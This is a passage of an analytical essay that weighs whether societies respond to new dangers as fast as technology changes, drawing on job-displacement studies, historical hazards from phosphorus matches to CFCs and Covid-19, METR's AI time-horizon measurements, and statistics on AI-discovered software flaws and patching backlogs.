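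Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Places versus people*, that the exposed areas had more than made up for their lost factory jobs by 2019. This appears to conflict with the earlier findings mainly because the studies divide by different numbers. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and 7,000 jobs. Its factory closes, cutting 1,000 jobs, and over the next fifteen years shops, clinics and restaurants add 1,200. The town then has 7,200 jobs, but if its adult population has grown to 10,800, only 67 per cent of adults have jobs, down from 70 per cent.

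The 2025 study also followed individual people through confidential government records. It found that the new jobs went largely to young people starting work and to immigrants rather than to the former factory workers. Most of these jobs were in relatively low-paying industries such as restaurants, shops and schools. The growth in service jobs was roughly ten times the number of factory workers who moved into them.

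The factory workers themselves became more likely to leave manufacturing and, surprisingly, less likely to take a job in another area. In places with fairly high exposure to imports (one standard deviation above the average), their employment rate had fallen about 1 percentage point by 2010. By 2019 it had mostly recovered, but they were less likely to hold well-paid jobs. Something similar had happened eighty years earlier to the older operators in Feigenbaum and Gross's study.

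A new technology often replaces part of a job, whereas foreign competition can close the whole plant. But once a worker loses her job, the cause makes little difference to how hard it is to find another. Coal's decline, which began in 1980, had the same kind of effect on American mining areas, where employment was still depressed more than 25 years later.

### Has the pace of occupational change risen?

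In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers measured whether workers in the United States have more change to adapt to now than in earlier periods, going back to 1880. They added up how much each occupation's share of all jobs rose or fell over a given period. For instance, if farming falls from 40 to 35 per cent of jobs and office work rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the total is 10 percentage points.

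By this measure, change had slowed. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest in the series, even though they included the spread of the personal computer and the internet. Earlier generations saw much larger shifts, with the end of mass farm employment and then the rise and decline of factory work. This agrees with Gordon's finding that innovation slowed after 1970.

The China shock happened during those calm years, and the places that Chinese competition hit hardest suffered lasting harm. A national total can stay low while a few places go through an upheaval, just as the switch to dial telephones took sixty years nationally but only minutes in Lawrence.

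Deming and his co-authors think the pace of change has picked up again. Jobs in science, engineering and computing grew by more than half as a share of employment after 2010, and retail sales jobs fell by a quarter in ten years. They think it is too early to know whether this will last or how much of it is due to AI. Their measure also misses changes within an occupation, such as an accountant now spending her day checking a machine's work.

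There is little sign that workers have become faster at adapting, contrary to what Crawford's view would suggest. In the 1920s and 1930s, other jobs for young women seem to have replaced the lost telephone operator jobs within a few years. American areas that faced Chinese competition took more than a decade to replace their lost factory jobs, and many of the workers never regained their earlier earnings. The shocks differ too much for a strict comparison, since AT&T eliminated one type of entry-level job, while Chinese competition closed the main employers of whole towns. Modern workers also have unemployment insurance and better schooling. But Americans now move much less often, which removes one of the main ways out of a declining town.

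### When adoption outruns retraining

In *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models what might happen if AI displaces people faster than they can retrain. He compares two economies that eventually automate the same jobs, but at different speeds. In both, displaced workers need retraining, and only a limited number can get it at once. If automation comes too fast, a queue forms, and the speed alone causes permanent harm because some of the people waiting become discouraged and leave the workforce for good.

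As a hypothetical example, suppose AI displaces 100,000 people at a steady rate, training programmes can take 10,000 a year, and anyone who would have to wait more than two years gives up. If the displacement takes ten years, nobody waits. If it takes eight, the wait gradually grows to two years, but everyone still gets a place. If it takes four, the programmes can take 40,000 people during those years and 20,000 over the next two, and the other 40,000 never retrain.

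This is a social version of the critical rate. The model does not show where that rate lies in a real economy, and its result depends on assuming that training capacity is fixed. A government that saw the queue growing could pay for more training places, though it would need to hire teachers quickly and know which jobs to train people for.

Evidence from earlier shocks only partly supports Levy Yeyati's model, which emphasizes people who leave the workforce. Some older telephone operators stopped working, but most of the factory workers in areas exposed to Chinese competition had found some kind of work by 2019. Much of their lasting loss came from having worse jobs, so the model may miss many of those harmed.

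The harm from job losses also depends on who loses their jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre scored occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job, based on workers' savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer and how many jobs their local area offers. Of about 37 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, about 26 million were in occupations with above-average scores. Software developers and lawyers, for example, tend to have savings and live in large cities. About 6 million workers had both high exposure and a low score. Most were in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86 per cent were women.

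This is encouraging, because AI may at first displace people who are better able to recover than weavers or factory workers were. But the scores describe how a worker would manage if she lost her job while most others kept theirs. A programmer's skills transfer easily when other companies are hiring programmers. If AI reduced the demand for programmers everywhere at once, her skills would be worth less and her savings would have to last longer.

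Clerical workers today are in a worse position than the young women who could no longer become telephone operators, because those women often became typists and secretaries, and AI threatens clerical work in general.

### Young workers and AI since 2022

So far AI seems to have affected young people looking for work more than people who already have jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment had fallen notably among early-career Americans in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. In August 2026 they estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

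French evidence is milder. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations. Employers may be hiring fewer young people on permanent contracts without reducing their staff, or offering them temporary work instead.

Experienced workers are affected too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that the chances of finding a job and of switching to a new one had fallen more for American workers with high exposure to AI than for others. The highly exposed workers were also changing their tasks within their jobs more often. People can therefore adapt without changing employer, in a way that occupational statistics would not record. But a worker who loses her job may now find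 it harder to get another.

None of this yet proves that AI is the cause. Technology companies hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, and higher interest rates also discouraged hiring. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* adds that researchers still define exposure to AI differently, and that even a solid result about current systems could soon be obsolete.

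If AI is responsible, employers are adapting to it by keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners, which is roughly what makes a slow decline bearable. This protects mid-career workers, who suffered most in the earlier cases. It works for young people only if they can start in another occupation, as would-be telephone operators did when they became secretaries and waitresses. AT&T's machines replaced one kind of job, but AI can do part of the work of junior programmers, customer-service agents and office clerks at the same time, so graduates who give up on one of these jobs may find that employers are also hiring fewer beginners in the next.

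## Whether societies now respond faster to new dangers

Crawford bases his optimism partly on two historical comparisons of health dangers. He writes that white phosphorus matches destroyed factory workers' jaws for more than 80 years before most countries banned them, while radium paint, which did similar damage, went out of use within 56 years. He also thinks the world coped better with Covid-19 than with the influenza of 1918. To test these comparisons, it helps to check the dates and to split each response into the time taken to detect the harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out.

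### Matches and radium paint

Manufacturers in Vienna first put phosphorus in matches in 1833, according to Stockman's *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw in Match-Workers*. Lorinser, a hospital surgeon in the city, published the first definite report of the jaw disease in 1845, with cases going back to 1839, according to Simon's *A Lecture on the Diseases of the Inferior Maxilla*. Detection therefore took about twelve years. The danger was still disputed in 1846, when *Asserted Injurious Effects of the Manufacture of Lucifer Matches* reported that a French doctor had visited the match factories around Paris and found no well-authenticated case among 2,000 workers.

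By 1865 chemists had a harmless substitute, red phosphorus, and *Phosphor-Necrosis* (1865) mentions a proposal to ban white phosphorus. Finland banned it in 1872, but Britain did not until 1908, and the United States imposed a prohibitive tax on white phosphorus matches only in 1912. The British government feared losing the export trade to foreign competitors, according to Devlin's *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (2023). It preferred to regulate working conditions, but enforced the rules weakly. When the match company Bryant and May failed to report 17 cases of poisoning, it paid about £25 in fines and costs. In the United States, one company held the patents on the safer methods and gave them up after a personal appeal from President Taft, according to *Annotations* (1911). For about forty years before the British and American measures, people knew about both the danger and the remedy,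 and most of the delay was in agreeing to use the remedy.

Crawford's figure for radium paint overstates how long it took to stop the harm. The paint's American developer, Sabin von Sochocky, began selling watches with glowing dials in 1913. The young women who painted such dials shaped their brushes with their lips and swallowed a little radium each time. In 1924 a dentist described "radium jaw" in one of them, and over the next two years the industry largely abandoned shaping brushes with the lips. *Radium in Humans* (Rowland, 1994) reports that researchers had found no radium-caused cancer in anyone who entered the industry after 1925. Factories went on using radium paint for decades, until safer radioactive materials replaced it (Coursey, 2022, *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*). The most important response therefore came about thirteen years after the paint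 went on sale, and this shorter delay supports Crawford's argument better than his own figure does.

But the remedy was unusually easy, since a painter could shape the tip of her brush with a cloth instead of her lips. Match factories tried better ventilation and automatic mixing, but some workers still fell ill.

The response to swallowed radium was also much slower outside the factories. Americans bought some 400,000 bottles of Radithor, a water containing radium, between 1925 and 1930, while dial painters were suing their former employer. Sales ended only after a well-known businessman who had drunk about 1,400 bottles died in 1932. The American Medical Association withdrew its approval of radium medicines the same year. So it took about two years from the dentist's report to protect most of the painters, and about eight to protect people who drank radium as a tonic.

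### Asbestos, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes when the first warnings about fourteen hazards came and what people did about them. The table combines some of its cases with the two above. Detection is the time from a product's introduction to the first prominent warning, agreement is the time from that warning to the first major decision to limit the harm, and action is the time from that decision until the dangerous use had largely ended.

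| Danger | Introduced | Warning | Decision | Time to detect | Time to agree | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus matches, Britain | 1833 | 1845 | 1908 | 12 years | 63 years | under 3 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 | 19 years | 33 years | 68 years |
| Lip-pointing with radium paint, US | 1913 | 1924 | 1924 | 11 years | under 1 year | about 2 years |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1923 | 1925 | 1973 | 2 years | 48 years | 22 years |
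| CFCs, worldwide | about 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | about 44 years | 13 years | 23 years |

The times do not shrink steadily from one row to the next. The most useful comparison is between radium and leaded petrol, because the warnings came a year apart in the same country. Agreement took less than a year for radium and nearly half a century for lead, so the state of science and communications can't explain the difference. The cost of the remedy probably explains much of it. Radium also visibly injured a small number of people, whereas lead slightly harmed a very large number, few of whom could have known it.

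Asbestos shows why some harms take so long to establish. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said that the other nine people in his workroom had all died at about thirty. The doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories now took more care over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Gee and Greenberg explain in *Asbestos* that manufacturers could repeat this argument for decades because the diseases appear ten to forty years after exposure, so evidence of harm always comes from older, dustier conditions. Nobody can prove that today's lower exposure is dangerous until another generation falls ill. Faster communications do not shorten that wait, although tests on animals or cells sometimes can.

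Britain's first asbestos rules, in 1931, covered only parts of manufacturing and led to two prosecutions by 1968. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. The Netherlands did not ban asbestos until 1993. A Dutch estimate suggests that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected between 1969 and 2030.

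*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that many experts warned of leaded petrol's likely effects on health at a one-day American hearing in 1925. When the United States finally began to remove the lead, health was not the main political reason. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins them, as the Oxford Lead Symposium explains. The removal of lead, which looks like a slow response to a poison, was therefore partly a side effect of dealing with smog.

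The ozone layer is Crawford's best example. CFCs were gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland calculated that they would drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, break up in ultraviolet light and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Detection had improved more than the 44 years in the table suggest. Molina and Rowland found the danger by calculation, before anyone had fallen ill or measured the damage, whereas doctors learned about phosphorus by treating people whose jaws were already rotting.

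Agreement was harder to reach. CFC manufacturers disputed the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but international efforts made little progress until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 (EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*). The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. It initially required only a 50 per cent cut by 1999 (Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*), but governments later strengthened it into a full phase-out. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman, one of the scientists who reported the hole, attributed the escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

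The response to climate change limits how far we can generalise from ozone. Governments recognised the problem as serious fairly quickly, setting up an international scientific panel in 1988 and signing a treaty in 1992. Yet in 2024 the world emitted over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. CFCs were easier to phase out because a handful of companies made most of them and could sell substitutes, whereas almost everyone used fossil fuels.

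### Influenza in 1918 and Covid-19

The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of the world's population. For the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization estimates that there were 14.9 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 per cent of the population. This difference doesn't measure how much the response improved, because the diseases were not equally deadly. The 1918 virus killed many healthy young adults, and doctors had no antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that often followed it.

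Scientists certainly identified the cause of the COVID-19 pandemic faster than that of the 1918 influenza pandemic. In 1918 many scientists blamed a bacterium, and nobody isolated a human influenza virus until 1933. In 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January, eleven days after Wuhan's health authorities announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases.

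Decisions were not clearly faster in 2020 than in 1918. In October 1918 St Louis closed its schools, theatres and churches two days after reporting its first civilian cases. Philadelphia took about sixteen days and held a large parade in the meantime. Richard Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch compared seventeen American cities in 2007 and found that those that took several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as those that did not. In 2020 most Western governments closed schools in March, about nine weeks after the virus's genome became available. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a first case in a traveller is weaker evidence of an epidemic than several cases in one city. But a mayor in 1918 could already close a theatre in an afternoon, so modern technology could do little to speed that up.

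### What the Covid-19 vaccines sped up

The Covid-19 vaccines are the strongest evidence that a technical response can speed up. The previous record for a vaccine against a new target was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech each had a Covid-19 vaccine in use within a year.

| Step | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles its vaccine's design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
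| First volunteer receives a dose of it | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Both companies begin large trials | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech announces its first results | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |

Design took two of the 326 days, so a computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. The quick design depended on years of earlier research into related viruses. Most of the remaining time went on testing. Companies and governments shortened the process by overlapping trial stages and paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

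Covid vaccine developers could not speed up the main measurement, because a trial has to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people and based their final result on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. The trial finished quickly partly because infections were so common. If they had been a tenth as common, it would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

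Delivering the vaccines and getting people to accept them took even longer. In January 2022, two years after scientists published the virus's genome, only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a first dose. In the United States, anyone who wanted a vaccine could easily get one by the summer of 2021, but about three in ten people had not completed the original course by May 2023.

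A fast response was also possible in 1957, when a new strain of influenza spread from Asia. American companies were delivering a vaccine about four months after news of the outbreak reached the United States. They already knew how to make influenza vaccines, and regulators did not require a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers. The biggest gain since then has been in responding to unfamiliar diseases.

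### Deaths from disasters and famines

Long-run figures on natural disasters cover many more events than Crawford's pairs. According to Our World in Data, which uses the disaster database EM-DAT, disasters killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s and around 50,000 a year in the 2010s. World population grew from about two billion to more than seven billion over the same period, so the annual death rate fell from about 25 per 100,000 people to less than one.

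The early figures for disaster deaths are unreliable. A few Chinese and Soviet droughts and floods account for most of the deaths in the 1920s and 1930s, and estimates for a single event can differ by millions. War and government policy contributed as much as the weather to some of those deaths. Early records also omit many smaller disasters, so the true fall could be larger than recorded. The decline is too large for these errors to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

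The reasons deaths fell are clearer in Bangladesh. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970. Another very strong cyclone killed about 3,400 in 2007, after the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to carry warnings from village to village. Forecasts gave people time to reach the shelters.

This is excellent evidence of a better ability to cope, but weaker evidence about responses to new dangers. Cyclones recur, so a government can learn from one and prepare for the next. The 37 years between these two storms would be a very long response time for a technology that changed completely every five years.

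Deaths from famine have also fallen. Alex de Waal, in *Mass Starvation* (2017), estimates that famines killed about ten million people a decade until the 1980s and far fewer afterwards. He treats famine mainly as a political failure. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, the country had railways, telephones and stored grain. Local officials sent inflated harvest reports, which modern communications carried faster, and the government went on collecting and exporting grain.

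### Why law falls behind

Lawyers call this difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant and colleagues describe two causes in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Many laws assume that technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them. Legislatures, agencies and courts also seem to be getting slower at changing the rules. The second cause contradicts a general version of Crawford's claim.

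Some evidence from the United States suggests that rulemaking procedures slow the response to new dangers. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard since 1981, and nineteen years in the slowest case. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not finalise a new one until 2024, which was 126 years after Lucy Deane's warning about asbestos. These procedures make an agency show its evidence and listen to the people its rules would affect, but they also add time to rulemaking, which was already the slowest stage of the response.

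An important improvement in law, which the pacing problem can obscure, is that many countries now require companies to test medicines and pesticides before selling them. A good test can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it, so no later response is needed. Testing works best for products that resemble earlier ones, because testers have to know what to look for.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. CFCs fit the first half of this dilemma well. The engineers who introduced them wanted a refrigerant that would not poison or burn anyone, and could not have known about chemical reactions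 that scientists worked out four decades later.

Most of the other cases fit less well, because the warnings came early. Experts objected to leaded petrol two years after it went on sale, when few cars or refineries depended on it. The European Environment Agency concluded from its case histories that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. If so, better detection will often bring warnings forward by much more than it brings responses forward.

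### Cases missing from the record

All these comparisons use hand-picked cases. Crawford was looking for examples of progress, and the European Environment Agency was looking for warnings that people had ignored. Some successes are hard to find because no harm occurred. American regulators' refusal to approve thalidomide around 1960 is famous only because the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children elsewhere.

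A list of completed responses can include fast responses to recent dangers but not slow ones, because the slow ones are not yet complete. If a product introduced in 2000 will take sixty years to bring under control, it will not appear on the list until 2060. The average response time will therefore seem to fall even if societies respond no faster than before.

Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. Workers in British asbestos factories used to point to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that the dust was safe. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the workers who had died were missing from the party. Societies that failed completely are similarly missing from later discussions of how well societies cope. Archaeologists can find traces of a local collapse, but nobody could study one that had killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg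 and Nick Bostrom made this argument formally in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The bias matters little for asbestos, because many people survived to record the deaths, but it matters a great deal for dangers that could kill everyone.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a danger to which a faster response can be worse. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. The system had raised the alarm within minutes, but acting on it immediately would have been the worst response. Chatham House, a British research institute, counted thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when someone came close to using nuclear weapons, in a report published in 2014.

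One failure of this kind could outweigh a long run of successes. Suppose the world deals promptly with 99 dangers and saves 100,000 lives each time, then mishandles one that kills 100 million people. Its average response time would look excellent, but it would have lost about ten times as many lives as it saved.

### Faster response and faster spread

The record partly supports Crawford's modest claim. Scientists detect many dangers sooner than they used to, and companies can develop some technical remedies much faster. Reaching agreement has not steadily become faster, and in American regulation it may have become slower.

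Testing his stronger claim, that responses have sped up relative to the pace of change, requires some measure of that pace. One possible measure is the number of people a danger reaches before the response works. Suppose a harmful product gains 10,000 users a year and regulators take twenty years to deal with it, by which time 200,000 people have used it. If a later product gains 100,000 users a year and regulators take ten years, a million people will have used it, five times as many, even though the regulators acted twice as fast.

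The European Environment Agency returned to its subject in 2013 and judged that technologies were spreading worldwide faster than society could understand and respond to their risks, according to Envirotech Online's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). That might be right, but a collection of late responses cannot show how quickly societies typically respond. The response to radium was quick, though it dealt with a small, slow-growing industry. Radium dial painting had employed fewer than 2,000 Americans in its first sixteen years, according to a 1929 federal estimate.

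The ozone agreement is similarly limited as evidence about acceleration. Governments reached it when American innovation as a whole had slowed, by Robert Gordon's measure. It shows that they could agree within thirteen years on a response to a danger that was building up over decades, but not how they would manage if the danger grew ten times as fast.

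## How well responses are keeping up with AI

Governments had decades to deal with the ozone layer, but AI has changed a great deal in two years. Whether people are keeping up depends on what they are trying to do. In computer security, there are fairly good figures for how fast both AI and the response to it are moving. There are fewer figures for science and law, and the evidence on accidents involving AI systems is mostly individual cases.

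### How fast AI is improving

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It asks skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and security, records how long each task takes them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model usually completes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon. For example, a model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half the one-hour tasks and hardly any day-long tasks.

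A model with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that the people who do them have about five years' experience on average but don't already know the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

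Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, roughly half METR's earlier estimate of seven months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, when METR tested them on new, harder tasks. Those two figures alone imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, so the exact rate depends on which models and tasks one includes. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold during a three-year response. Rules written at the start would apply to very different systems by the end, although this growth would not make AI a thousand times more dangerous.

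METR also examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and that about 80 per cent of the acceleration probably came from using AI to develop AI. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

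### Why progress is getting harder to measure

METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if it has tasks long enough for the model to fail some of them, and people have to do those tasks first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Each doubling of the time horizon roughly doubles this cost.

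Without enough long tasks, the estimates become very imprecise. METR's estimate for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers over thirteen months of progress. METR's longer tasks have helped for now, but it will soon need even longer ones.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is still strongest at work that a computer can check, but much of the response to AI depends on judgement, such as deciding which danger to address first or whether a rule is fair. AI may therefore speed up invention more than it speeds up the response.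 Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at hard-to-score tasks too, so this difference may not last.

Real work is also harder for AI than METR's tasks are. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That is a time horizon of a few hours, when public models were reaching up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

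Naam's objection is a good reason not to read METR's figure as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary job. But OpenAI's figures also show fast progress. In March, its agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they could complete at least 23 per cent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

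OpenAI also found that its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, a rate that doubles it about every ten months. One safety method can work for many models, so safety work does not have to grow as fast as the models' abilities. But if it grows much more slowly, each hour of it has to achieve more.

### More software flaws, and more attacks

Security organisations give each publicly reported software flaw an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another database listed 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) points out that part of the increase comes from some organisations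 adding old flaws to the records.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared the number of flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws with the number of new CVEs. The ratio fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026 and has stayed there since.

A steady percentage sounds reassuring, but 1.4 per cent of 48,150 is 674 and 1.4 per cent of 100,222 is about 1,400. At a constant ratio, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled along with the total. The actual increase is smaller so far, because the ratio was higher in 2025. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its exploited list that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), and 1,363 by mid-November 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). That is about 1.5 times as many with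 six weeks of the year left, or about 1.8 times if the average pace continues. (The list includes older flaws that attackers have only recently been caught using, so 1.4 per cent is not the share of 2026's own flaws that they have exploited.)

Most of the increase came in the second half of the year.

| Period | Flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 884 | 74 |
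| January to June 2026 | 495 | 83 |
| 1 July to 13 November 2026 | 868 | 194 |

Optimists had good evidence in July. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no rise in the US government's list of exploited flaws. Garrity found that attackers had used roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about the same as in earlier years, but he warned that exploitation often comes months or years later and that it was too early to draw conclusions. The monthly number has since more than doubled. The true rise could be smaller, because VulnCheck may have become better at spotting attacks, but the July figures are out of date.

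Attackers are also moving faster. The median time between a flaw being published and first known to be exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some attacks come much sooner. When VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigerators, its decoy systems recorded the first attempt to exploit them an hour and forty minutes after the flaws appeared in the American database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the device in March, so owners had to keep it off the internet or replace it.

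In June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA changed its rules to require federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. To decide how urgent a flaw is, CISA considers whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether they already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies can act this quickly on a few flaws partly because they can leave many others until later.

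### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A newly recorded software flaw has often existed for years, so it is not a new danger in the way that a new chemical is. Finding it is the first step towards repairing it, and large software companies are fixing far more flaws than before. Oracle fixed 1,449 in its July 2026 update, up from 309 in the same update a year earlier. Google fixed 433 in one update to its Chrome browser, 401 of them found by its own staff, compared with 11 in an equivalent update in 2025. This supports Crawford's view, because the companies used the same advance to find the flaws that they then fixed.

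Open-source software, which anyone can use for free, often depends on a few volunteers. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in this software and keeps a public count of the results. Openwall (2026) quotes the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Flaws patched | Share patched | Not yet patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
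| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled in five months, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, so the figures can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view. The two totals are not perfectly comparable because Anthropic has since stopped counting some duplicates and withdrawn reports (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

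VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the result look much worse by comparing nearly 12,000 new findings with the 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, only 15 more than in September. But "marked fixed" clearly undercounts repairs. Anthropic separately counts 629 reported flaws that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered the report. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Maintainers therefore patched about 208 more flaws in roughly two months.

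Even the corrected figures show little sign that maintainers are catching up. They have patched a steady 100 or so flaws a month since May. At that rate, clearing the current backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. A released patch also has to be installed before it protects anyone.

However, some reports in the backlog do not describe real security flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for everything it had. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of these unchecked reports by November. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated six as minor, while the other nine were still pending.

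Checking flaws before they are reported is also slow. Anthropic's models have found 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms have reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of those, but many confirmed flaws have not reached maintainers because nobody has had time to write and send the reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, describes a much smaller AI search run by his own organisation. The organisation checks every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 it has sent. The sample is small and Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison, but the result suggests that careful checking saves maintainers a lot of work.

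### What a growing backlog can mean

A backlog may mean that people are failing to cope, but it can also build up while they are starting to adapt, because hiring, reorganising and learning new tools take time. In the early months, these two situations can look much the same.

Suppose maintainers receive 650 valid reports a month, about the rate at which Anthropic has been sending reports. In one case they repair 100 flaws every month, and in the other they start at 100 and repair 25 per cent more each month.

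| Month | Backlog if repairs stay at 100 | Backlog if repairs grow | Repairs that month if they grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,650 | 1,569 | 156 |
| 6 | 3,300 | 2,774 | 305 |
| 9 | 4,950 | 3,270 | 596 |
| 12 | 6,600 | 2,379 | 1,164 |

In month 3 the backlogs differ by only 5 per cent, but monthly repairs are already more than 50 per cent higher in the improving case, which clears its whole backlog in month 15. Repairs per month are therefore a much better early sign than backlog size. By that measure, Anthropic's open-source figures favour the pessimistic reading so far, and those from Oracle and Google favour the optimistic one.

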